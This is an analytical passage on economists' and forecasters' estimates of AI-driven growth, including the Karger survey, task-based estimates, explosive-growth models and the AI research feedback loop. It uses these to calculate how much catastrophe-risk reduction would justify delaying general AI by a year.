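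- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days.

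An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The rapid scenario is therefore close to general AI, and goes beyond it by including robots that can work in any home or factory. The scenarios do not specify how widely firms use these abilities, so participants had to judge that themselves.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only about 3 percent completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than the economists invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Correcting for experience and continent lowered the growth forecasts somewhat. Karger and colleagues suspect that some participants stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed historical data prominently.

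### Growth with rapid AI progress and without it

The median economist expects growth of 2.5 percent a year, both in the five years to 2030 and in the five years to 2050. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. In the slow scenario, the economists' median for 2030 is also 2.0 percent, which suggests that they add the extra half point mostly to account for AI.

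They gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14 percent, against 47 percent for the moderate one and 39 percent for the slow one. If rapid progress happens, the median economist expects growth of 3.3 percent by 2030 and 3.5 percent by 2050. The other groups expect more:

| Median growth forecast for the five years to 2050 | Own view of AI progress | Rapid scenario | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
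| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.0 points |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent | 1.5 points |
| General public | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent | 1.7 points |
| AI experts | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent | 2.3 points |

Accounts of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* quote both 3.5 percent and "around 4%" for the rapid scenario. The lower figure is the economists' median, while the higher one describes "experts", which seems to include the AI experts and superforecasters as well. The difference doesn't seem to come from a revision, since the abstract is the same in the working paper, dated March 2026, and on the Chicago Fed's page from May.

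Even 4 percent is low for an economy in which machines outperform people at most work. The United States grew at about that rate between 1951 and 1973, although its population was also growing faster then. The economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of energy and chips, or thought that ageing, trade wars and lower immigration would offset part of the gain. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, reports that some economists also argue that rapid progress could reduce GDP by causing unrest or leading many people to stop working. The participants with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh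 these effects.

A delay calculation depends on the difference in growth between scenarios. By 2030, the economists' growth forecast is 1.3 points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, but only 0.7 points higher than under moderate progress, for which the median is 2.6 percent. If delaying general AI left people with the tools of the moderate scenario, 0.7 points would be the better measure of what they lose. By 2050, the economists' forecast under rapid progress is one point higher than their overall forecast. This slightly understates the effect of rapid progress, because the overall forecast already includes some chance of it.

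The typical household would gain much less than these growth rates suggest. With growth of 3.5 percent a year, the economy in 2050 would be 25 percent larger than on the economists' own view of AI progress. But they forecast a median household income only 7 percent higher in the rapid scenario, at $100,000 compared with $93,175 on their own view. They expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth in the rapid scenario, up from 71 percent in 2023. They also don't expect people to be more satisfied with their lives. Their median forecast of life satisfaction in 2050, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 6.5 with rapid progress and 6.7 without that assumption.

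These answers matter because Jones's model assumes that everyone consumes the average amount. If most of the extra income goes to people who are already rich, delaying it reduces welfare less than the model implies, and the difference could be large when gamma is 2.

### What the experts disagree about

People can disagree about AI's effect on growth because they expect different AI capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts in 2025 and concluded that the disagreement was mostly about capabilities. Karger and colleagues tested this with their scenarios and concluded that it was mostly about effects.

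Their method splits up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. Participants gave a range as well as a best guess, both for their own view and for the rapid scenario, and the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each set of answers. From these they worked out what each person must expect if progress is slow or moderate. Now imagine drawing one of the two scenarios at random according to its probability, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's distribution. The results of many such draws differ for four reasons:

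| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7 percent |
| Forecasters disagree about growth within a scenario | 16.1 percent |
| Each forecaster is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9 percent |
| Forecasters disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3 percent |

The second and fourth rows measure disagreement between people. Disagreement about how AI of a given capability would affect growth is about fifty times as large as disagreement about how capable AI will be. The forecasts for 2050 give nearly the same shares. Each person's own uncertainty is much larger than either kind of disagreement.

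The economists disagree about AI progress, despite the 0.3 percent figure. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Their disagreement has little effect on the growth forecasts because they expect similar growth in every scenario. Karger and colleagues explain the method with an invented example in which growth is 6 to 8 percent with rapid progress and 2 to 2.4 percent otherwise. The gap between the scenarios accounts for 89 percent of the variance in that example, compared with 5.1 percent in the economists' real answers.

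The result therefore describes a group who nearly all think that capability makes a modest difference. It is much less informative about the dispute between these economists and those who predict explosive growth, which Cunningham was mainly trying to explain. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so two people who both assume it may be thinking of very different machines, and the method would count their disagreement as economic. Karger and colleagues concede this but think the effect is small, since participants made broadly similar assumptions in their written explanations.

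An economic model from the Anthropic Institute illustrates Cunningham's side of the argument. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) used it to compare three paths of AI capability. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030. On the extreme path, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Karger's economists expected far less use of AI, even with rapid progress. Their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030, and assisting with work is much less than doing it.

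Much of the disagreement is thus about adoption. The answers of a separate, later panel in February 2026 support this reading. It gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the main survey's participants did, but its economic forecasts were little different.

### Why similar methods give higher figures than Acemoglu's

Several estimates in this band come from the same kind of calculation as Acemoglu's, which multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the saving on that work. They are higher mainly because they assume AI affects more of the economy.

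The clearest case is a 2023 estimate by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. According to *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), Cunningham's collection of forecasts, they assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive on average, which is close to Acemoglu's 27 percent saving in labour costs. But they get an 18 percent increase in productivity over ten years, which implies that they apply the 30 percent to about 60 percent of the economy, while Acemoglu applies his saving to 4.6 percent. They also add a lasting increase of one point in the growth rate, which Acemoglu's method excludes. Together the two effects would nearly double output in twenty years.

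Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent, or roughly 0.7 points a year if the gain took ten years. Its analysts also started from a database of work tasks. They assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and left out jobs done outdoors or with heavy physical labour. The large difference from Acemoglu is in the next step. He kept only 23 percent of the exposed tasks, while they treated a job as likely to be replaced if AI could do at least half of its tasks, and as likely to get help from AI if the share was 10 to 49 percent.

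However, they expected the gains to begin late, because past productivity booms started about twenty years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology. Goldman's more recent forecast for the whole economy is consistent with a late start, with no visible AI boom this decade. It is one of eight forecasts for 2025 to 2029 that Karger and colleagues place between 1.9 and 2.1 percent a year.

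*AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, uses the same exposure ratings as Acemoglu. It estimates that AI will add 0.5 to 1.3 points a year to TFP, depending on how quickly firms adopt it and how many tasks are profitable to automate. If firms automated every task that Acemoglu counts as exposed, instead of 23 percent of them, his formula would give 2.9 percent over ten years, or about 0.3 points a year. Reaching 0.5 points would also take a wider definition of exposed work or a larger saving on each task.

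The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published two ranges that are similar when both are expressed as TFP. In 2024 its economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year in TFP. The 2025 estimate is 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries highly exposed to AI, but it is for labour productivity, which also rises when firms buy more equipment per worker. Dividing the 2025 range by 1.75, Acemoglu's ratio of the rise in GDP to the rise in TFP, gives 0.23 to 0.74 points. The TFP figures are the ones to use in a delay calculation, as with Acemoglu's estimate.

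The OECD's economists estimate exposure separately for each industry and allow prices and spending to adjust, which reduces the total gain. As AI makes some services cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on things that AI hardly affects, such as personal care. Slow productivity growth in those industries then holds back the whole economy more.

| Forecast | Gain per year | Measure |
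|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | TFP |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 points | TFP |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points | Labour productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 points | TFP |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | About 0.7 points | Global GDP |

Nearly all of these forecasts cover about ten years, and there is little reason to extend them much further. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains in growth to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. In Alexander Arnon's 2025 projection for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, for example, AI raises GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 but only 3.7 percent by 2075, so most of the later decades add very little.

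### What the productivity data can settle

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the differences between growth forecasts to assumptions that we can already test. The data should help separate the top of this band from the bottom. US TFP has recently grown by about 1 percent a year, and the computer boom of the late 1990s added around 0.65 points to TFP growth. If AI added a full point, TFP growth would double, which should be visible after several years of data. Acemoglu's 0.07 points would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

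GDP is a less reliable sign, because it includes the money companies spend on AI before anyone benefits from using it. A new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, whether or not it later makes other businesses more productive. In August 2026, The Business Times' *Economists boost US growth forecasts for third quarter* gave an estimate that AI-related investment might exceed $1 trillion that year. Even with this spending, the economists in the report expected growth of only 2 to 2.2 percent through 2027.

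Studies of firms and workers can measure effects that don't show up in national data, but they often measure only one step of production. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. MIT Sloan reported these results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. If the extra programs attract few users, the 30 percent increase in releases overstates the benefit.

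A forecaster who took the 180 percent as the gain in software production would therefore get far too high a figure. The same caution applies to the writing and customer service experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate, which measured how quickly people finished single tasks. But the study shows only how much of the gain had reached users so far, and the gap may shrink as companies reorganise.

The labour market evidence is also hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other work. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI, so something else may explain part of it. Even if AI caused the whole decline, we could not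 infer from it how much more the economy produces.

These data can't show what general AI would add, because they come from firms using more limited tools. If productivity rose strongly before general AI arrived, a large effect from general AI would be more plausible, but people would also keep the earlier gain during a delay.

### The break-even point for one or two added points

Suppose that general AI raises growth permanently from 2 to 3 percent a year, the difference that the economists expect by 2050. A one-year delay then leaves consumption about 1 percent lower in every later year than it would have been. At gamma 1, the calculation with the standard settings is as follows:

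1. Welfare with AI is 6 / 0.02 + 0.03 / 0.02² = 375 years of today's consumption, compared with 350 without it.
2. The gain of 25 years is 6.7 percent of 375, which is the adopt-or-never cutoff.
3. A one-year delay loses 1.98 percent of the gain, so the break-even risk reduction is 6.7 × 0.0198, or 0.13 percentage points.

At gamma 2, AI raises welfare from 325 to 330, so the cutoff for the risk of catastrophe is 1.5 percent. A year's delay loses 3.92 percent of the gain, so it is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than 0.059 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,700. At gamma 1, the delay must lower the risk by more than about 1 in 760. The loss from delay is equivalent to about $20,000 a person at gamma 1 and $8,000 at gamma 2.

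If AI adds two points to annual growth, which is near the AI experts' forecast, the break-even is 0.25 points at gamma 1 and 0.098 points at gamma 2. Doubling the extra growth nearly doubles the break-even at gamma 1 but raises it by only about two thirds at gamma 2, because people there get closer to the ceiling on utility.

All these figures are for extra growth that lasts forever, but the survey stops at 2050 and most of the task-based forecasts stop after ten years. The table therefore also shows what happens if growth returns to 2 percent and people keep the higher income they have reached.

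| Extra growth from AI | Break-even at gamma 1 | Break-even at gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point, lasting | 0.068 points | 0.033 points |
| One point, lasting | 0.13 points | 0.059 points |
| Two points, lasting | 0.25 points | 0.098 points |
| One point for 25 years | 0.054 points | 0.043 points |
| One point for ten years | 0.025 points | 0.024 points |
| Two points for ten years | 0.050 points | 0.045 points |

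How long the growth lasts can matter more than how fast it is. Two extra points of growth for ten years have a lower break-even than one extra point forever, at either value of gamma. If the gain is temporary, the choice of gamma hardly matters, as with Acemoglu's estimate.

The economists' own uncertainty covers a much wider range, with a typical 80 percent interval of 1 to 7 percent growth for the rapid scenario in 2050. If growth were 7 percent forever instead of 2, the break-even would be 0.52 points at gamma 1 and 0.16 at gamma 2. At 1 percent, growth would be lower than in the world without AI, so postponing AI would not reduce income. Part of the range comes from uncertainty about wars, immigration and other influences on growth over 25 years besides AI.

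The reason economists gave for their modest forecasts may lower the break-even further. In the formula, delaying general AI by a year delays all its benefits by a year. But if companies first have to reorganise, train staff and wait for new power stations, much of this work could continue during the delay. General AI would then arrive in an economy better prepared to use it, which would make up for some of the lost year.

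## Forecasts of explosive growth

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050 even if AI outperforms people at most work. Other forecasters think similar AI would lead to growth of 30 percent a year or more, which would double the economy in under three years. They think the number of people has limited growth for the past century, and that such AI would remove this limit.

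### How growth could feed on itself

Living standards rise in the long run because people find better ways of making things. Unlike a machine or a worker, a new idea can serve everyone at once. A country that doubles its factories and workforce can make about twice as much as before, or more than twice as much if it has also found better methods.

For most of history, population and technology grew in a feedback loop. Better farming fed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth very slowly accelerated. The loop broke around 1900, as families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Higher output could still buy more machines, but it no longer led to more people, so the number of potential researchers grew slowly and growth stopped accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that AI could restore the loop. If machines can do all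 human work, including research, an economy can use its output to build more machine workers instead of waiting for people to be born.

Economists describe the research part of the loop with an idea production function. In a simple form, leaving out a constant, it is

growth rate of ideas = (research effort)^λ / (ideas)^φ

"Ideas" here means total factor productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how much harder new ideas are to find once people have found the easy ones. For the growth rate to stay constant, the top of the fraction has to grow as fast as the bottom, which gives

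long-run growth rate of ideas = (λ / φ) × growth rate of research effort

Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for λ / φ from research on the US economy. At that value, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. With human researchers, growth is steady as long as their number rises at a steady rate, and it fades if their number levels off.

Now suppose output can buy machine workers and machine researchers. If output rises by 1 percent, society can buy 1 percent more of every input that it builds. Those extra inputs raise output by β (beta) percent without any new ideas. Research effort also rises by 1 percent, and the better ideas that result eventually add another 0.32 percent. The first 1 percent has then led to a further β + 0.32 percent. If this sum is below 1, each round of reinvestment brings a smaller gain than the last and growth fades. If it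 is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is above 1, each round brings a larger gain and growth accelerates.

Acceleration therefore requires β to be above 0.68. If doubling all the inputs doubles output, β is 1 and the sum is 1.32, well above the threshold of 1. Erdil and Besiroglu regard the prediction as robust because growth can still accelerate if ideas get a good deal harder to find and doubling the inputs somewhat less than doubles output.

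In the accelerating case, the yearly increase in output is proportional to output raised to a power c greater than 1. With c equal to 1, this would be ordinary compound growth. With c above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and output becomes infinite after

1 / ((c − 1) × starting growth rate) years

For example, if c = 1.32, an economy that starts at 10 percent growth reaches 30 percent after 21 years, and its growth rate becomes infinite about ten years later. If it starts at 3 percent, that takes a century. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so something missing from the equation has to limit growth by that date, which is often called a singularity.

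Growth could also become explosive without any new ideas. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, technology stands still and investment buys AI workers along with ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost of a system that does one person's work is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They assume that such a system needs about as much computation as a human brain, for which they use an estimate of 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 prices that costs about $15,000, so a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough, which is ordinary for a Western country.

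The $15,000 figure is uncertain. Higher estimates for the brain reach 10^16 operations a second, which would raise the cost to $150,000 and require the economy to invest everything it produced. However, the price of computation has been halving about every two and a half years, and at that pace a tenfold gap would close in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, and industrial robots cost around $100,000 each. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews a wider range of growth models and reaches a similar conclusion, that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would be enough by itself to speed up growth dramatically.

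Growth in output does not always raise consumption per person, which is what a delay calculation counts. If output doubles only because the population has doubled, people are no richer on average. Digital workers would not consume what they produced, so the extra output would go to people, who might have little use for fifty times as much of the same goods. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this objection and accept that explosive growth would be much harder if AI could not speed up research. They reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest people in their own country would multiply output many times without new technology.

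### The forecasts from 2021 to 2025

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, relies on the same loop. Its main assumption is that AI lets capital substitute for labour, restoring the conditions under which growth used to accelerate.

Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year and gave it a 30 percent chance. Erdil and Besiroglu describe that chance as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, while Houlden reports it without the condition. A delay calculation needs the conditional probability, because a delay postpones benefits only if general AI would otherwise have arrived. If the 30 percent chance already includes the possibility that general AI never arrives, the conditional probability must be higher.

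Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" given near-complete automation, and that any estimate below 20 percent is unreasonably low. In their introduction, they give even odds to the stronger claim that widespread automation will happen and explosive growth will follow. The two estimates are consistent only if automation this century is close to certain, which they say they find plausible but do not argue for in the paper.

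The case for explosive growth rests almost entirely on theory. Nearly every standard growth model predicts an explosion once AI can replace people in most tasks, and the models also explain why growth accelerated before 1900 and then stopped accelerating. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share their most important assumption, that machines become a good substitute for labour. No economist has observed an economy in which that was true. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the need to extrapolate beyond observed conditions as a reason not to be confident in either direction.

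In 2025, Epoch AI, the research organisation where both of them worked, turned the argument into a simulation called GATE. In the model, spending on chips and software research determines how capable AI becomes, capability determines what share of tasks firms can automate, and automation raises output, which pays for more chips and research. Investors choose how much to spend, while adjustment costs slow sudden expansions. Users can change the assumptions to see which ones matter to the growth path, but the results aren't independent evidence that those assumptions are true.

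These forecasters have since become more specific about what an explosion would require. Davidson's 2026 work derives the conditions for an explosion instead of giving a single overall probability. Epoch AI still publishes arguments that automated research would probably lead to an explosion, along with doubts about the usual evidence for it.

### Tasks that stay hard

The best-known objection comes from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In their model, AI is the latest form of automation and can produce anything from modest growth to a singularity. But some tasks may be essential and resist improvement, and these limit how fast the whole economy grows, much as personal care does in the OECD's estimates. An economy can therefore automate nearly everything and still grow slowly. For example, an AI system might design a bridge in a minute, but the bridge would still take two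 years to build if the work on site went no faster than before.

How severe this is depends on how easily people can replace the output of hard tasks with more of the easy ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). At zero, no amount of one thing makes up for a lack of another. Erdil and Besiroglu work out an extreme case in which AI makes most tasks practically free and all other resources move to the remaining share f. Output then rises by a factor of

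(1 / f)^(1 / (1 − σ))

| Share of tasks AI cannot do cheaply | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10 percent | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 5 percent | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times |

US studies suggest that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is between 0.45 and 0.87, so one third is a pessimistic value. Even at that value, output rises eightfold when machines do three quarters of all tasks. The remaining tasks limit how far the economy can grow, but the speed of automation determines whether growth is explosive along the way. An eightfold rise takes eight years at 30 percent annual growth and thirty years at about 7 percent.

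The table probably overstates how much AI would raise output, because it assumes unlimited machine effort on every automated task. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than there are people in the US labour force. If AI never added more than nine times the effort people supply now, output could rise at most tenfold. They admit that there is no good evidence about f.

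f might stay high for two reasons unrelated to what AI can do. People may want a human therapist or teacher, just as they watch human chess players although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu think such preferences cover 5 to 10 percent of tasks. AI may also remain too unreliable to work unsupervised. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that growth might well not become explosive if this unreliability keeps people in a quarter of all tasks and σ is as low as one third. Safety research that made AI reliable enough to work alone would then increase AI's economic benefits, and the gains from some of the work done during a delay would cover that work's cost.

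Charles Jones has since developed the objection with Christopher Tonetti in a model of "weak links", which lowers expectations for AI in the short and medium term. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), however, find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI can learn to do the last and hardest tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition from the first noticeable effects to full automation could take thirty or forty years at the slowest. They also point out that if automation is steady, most of the growth would come near the end, when the final bottlenecks disappear.

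### Physical limits, regulation and harder ideas

Growth of 30 percent a year can't continue for long on one planet. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of the habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could rise roughly a hundredfold even without any gain in efficiency, which would take less than eighteen years at 30 percent a year. Physical limits thus allow explosive growth, but only temporarily, so a delay formula that assumes growth forever will overstate the loss from delay.

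The speed at which the economy can build things is a tighter constraint. China grew about 10 percent a year for a sustained period while catching up with richer countries, and reached about 15 percent at its fastest. Explosive growth would be twice that peak rate, with no richer economy to copy. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI would help build the factories too. They use the long history of accelerating growth to estimate a roughly 40 percent chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold, but their final figure is lower because automation could still produce a temporary burst of growth.

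They also think that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the rewards for evading it would be enormous. Their precedent is England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out both, along with blueprints, and by the 1840s the government had given up. They expect AI regulation to work much like nuclear arms control, in which countries coordinate but have not stopped weapons from spreading.

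Events in 2026 give the objection more weight. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of the year. Even small obstacles to deploying AI would reduce the revenue that pays for the next round of chips. A delay calculation should use the growth rate that voters and regulators would allow after general AI arrives. If they would hold growth to 5 percent, a delay postpones only 5 percent growth, even if the technology could have produced more.

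The formula already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through φ. Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that this alone would prevent an explosion, since a large number of digital workers could raise output without any new ideas. A newer objection concerns λ. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that more researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Standard models assume that each doubling of researchers brings the same proportional gain, regardless of how many there are. This may be reasonable for the numbers of human researchers in the historical data, but automation could multiply those numbers by thousands. If λ falls as the number of researchers grows, 0.32 is too high a value for the period being forecast. Even so, Epoch AI expects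 that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

The economist William Nordhaus tested economic data for signs of an approaching singularity and concluded in 2021 that it was not near. He reasoned that if computers and software can substitute for other inputs, then as they get cheaper they should take a growing share of the economy, capital should earn a growing share of income, and productivity growth should pick up. His data predate today's language models, so the tests can't settle how those models will affect growth. The tests might also give little warning, because if the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, growth could look ordinary until late in the process.

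### Whether AI research feeds on itself

A feedback loop that runs through the whole economy needs robots, factories and power stations, which take years to build. A smaller loop could run within AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. This loop could move quickly because copying software takes little time, although researchers still need computing power for experiments and data for training.

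*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a contribution to a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that automating ordinary work may add more to output than automating research in AI, chip design and weapons. It argues that this research would matter more for national power, so governments would be under pressure to automate it first. It also mentions a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips and the chips run more AI.

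Davidson and colleagues' 2026 paper models several feedback loops at once. Research in one field raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI progress, the economy reaches a singularity within six years when AI fully automates software research and does only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. An explosion might therefore not require AI to replace most workers first, although the 2021 and 2023 forecasts assumed that it would. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research and does not estimate how near that is.

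Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the software loop was by September 2026. They follow one improvement around it. A better algorithm lets developers train a more capable model with the same computing power. The more capable model contributes more to research, and the extra research finds better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

return to research × extra research per point of capability × points of capability from better algorithms > 1

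They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The inputs are as follows:

1. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so it is about 1.
2. When algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on the natural log scale), the index rises by about 6.5 points.
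3. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or 15 percent.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, and reaching the threshold would require a roughly tenfold gain over the same span. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to keep AI progress accelerating by themselves.

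A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress, though progress continues to depend on people adding chips and researchers. At 9 percent a point, the loop's strength is about 0.56, so each improvement leads to another a little over half its size, and so on. Together they add up to about 2.3 times the original improvement.

The fourfold estimate is probably too high. It is the staff's own impression of their work with Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Faster engineers also don't speed up research in proportion, because experiments still take computing power.

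The threshold is uncertain too, but the error could go the other way, since the true threshold may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the estimates they list go up to tenfold when every stage of development is included. If the true figure were ten and research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so the 9 percent would be enough. Because the conclusion depends so much on one disputed number, it is better evidence that the loop is fairly close to the threshold than that it is below it.

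The loop also seems to be getting stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that went to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Both companies have reasons to advertise such results, though the direction is plausible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. In August 2025, forecasters gave lower odds to a less dramatic event, a tripling of the growth rate of effective computing power by 2029. The median forecast was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters.

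There are several reasons to think the loop will weaken as AI takes over more of the work. *Does AI speed up research?* compares research to picking apples, with AI as a robot that is cheaper than a person but can reach only the low branches. Once the low apples are gone, only a better robot helps. As of March 2026, AI agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's time, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth.

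*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the usual models on similar grounds. They treat more AI researchers as a substitute for better ones, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Efficiency gains let AI do more of the work it can already do, but it must become more capable to take on new tasks. Benjamin Jones (2025) also argues that AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it can do, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks in each field. An estimate for software may not carry over to cancer research.

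Computing power could be the bottleneck. If new algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, as some of the research that Cunningham and colleagues review suggests, then better software can't replace more chips, and progress would stall until companies had built them. Gains might also come in spurts. Suppose that training needs two programs and AI can improve only one of them. Once the improved program takes almost no time, the other accounts for nearly all of the training time, and improving the first one further barely helps.

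The loop could also accelerate without doing much for the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI companies can easily train models to optimise code because they can check automatically whether it runs faster. Progress might therefore be very fast in programming and mathematics but slow in fields where results are harder to check. A delay would then postpone less economic benefit than one would expect from the pace of AI research, even if the narrow systems were already dangerous.

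The two 2026 papers are compatible, though they seem to conflict, and the economist Basil Halperin is an author of both. Davidson and colleagues work out what would follow if AI took over software research completely, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far the feedback had progressed when people still did much of that research.

### What a year's delay costs at 30 percent growth

In Jones's model with the standard settings, growth of 30 percent forever gives the following results. At gamma 1:

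1. Welfare with AI is 6 / 0.02 + 0.30 / 0.02² = 1,050 years of today's consumption, compared with 350 without it.
2. The adopt-or-never cutoff is 700 / 1,050, or 66.7 percent.
3. A one-year delay loses 1.98 percent of the gain, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1.3 percentage points.

At gamma 2, welfare rises from 325 to 346.9 and the cutoff is 6.3 percent. A one-year delay loses 3.92 percent of the gain, so the break-even is 0.25 points. The loss is equivalent to about $550,000 a person at gamma 1 and $34,000 at gamma 2. Moving from 10 percent growth to explosive growth nearly doubles the break-even at gamma 1 but raises it only from 0.19 to 0.25 points at gamma 2, where people are already near the ceiling on utility.

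Physical limits rule out 30 percent growth forever, so shorter periods of explosive growth are worth trying. In Jones's model, where growth compounds continuously, fifteen years at 30 percent make people about ninety times as rich as today, close to the hundredfold increase that Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible. Another case uses their pessimistic example of bottlenecks, with an eightfold gain on top of normal growth, spread over thirty years. In both cases, growth then returns to 2 percent and people keep their gains.

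The forecasters are also far from certain that growth would be explosive. We can account for their doubts by averaging the welfare from explosive growth with the welfare from a more ordinary outcome, here lasting growth of 3 percent. The table uses two probabilities of explosive growth, 50 percent from Erdil and Besiroglu and 30 percent from Davidson, and treats both as conditional on general AI.

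| Growth with general AI | Break-even for one year, gamma 1 | Break-even for one year, gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent, lasting | 1.3 points | 0.25 points |
| 30 percent for 15 years | 0.68 points | 0.25 points |
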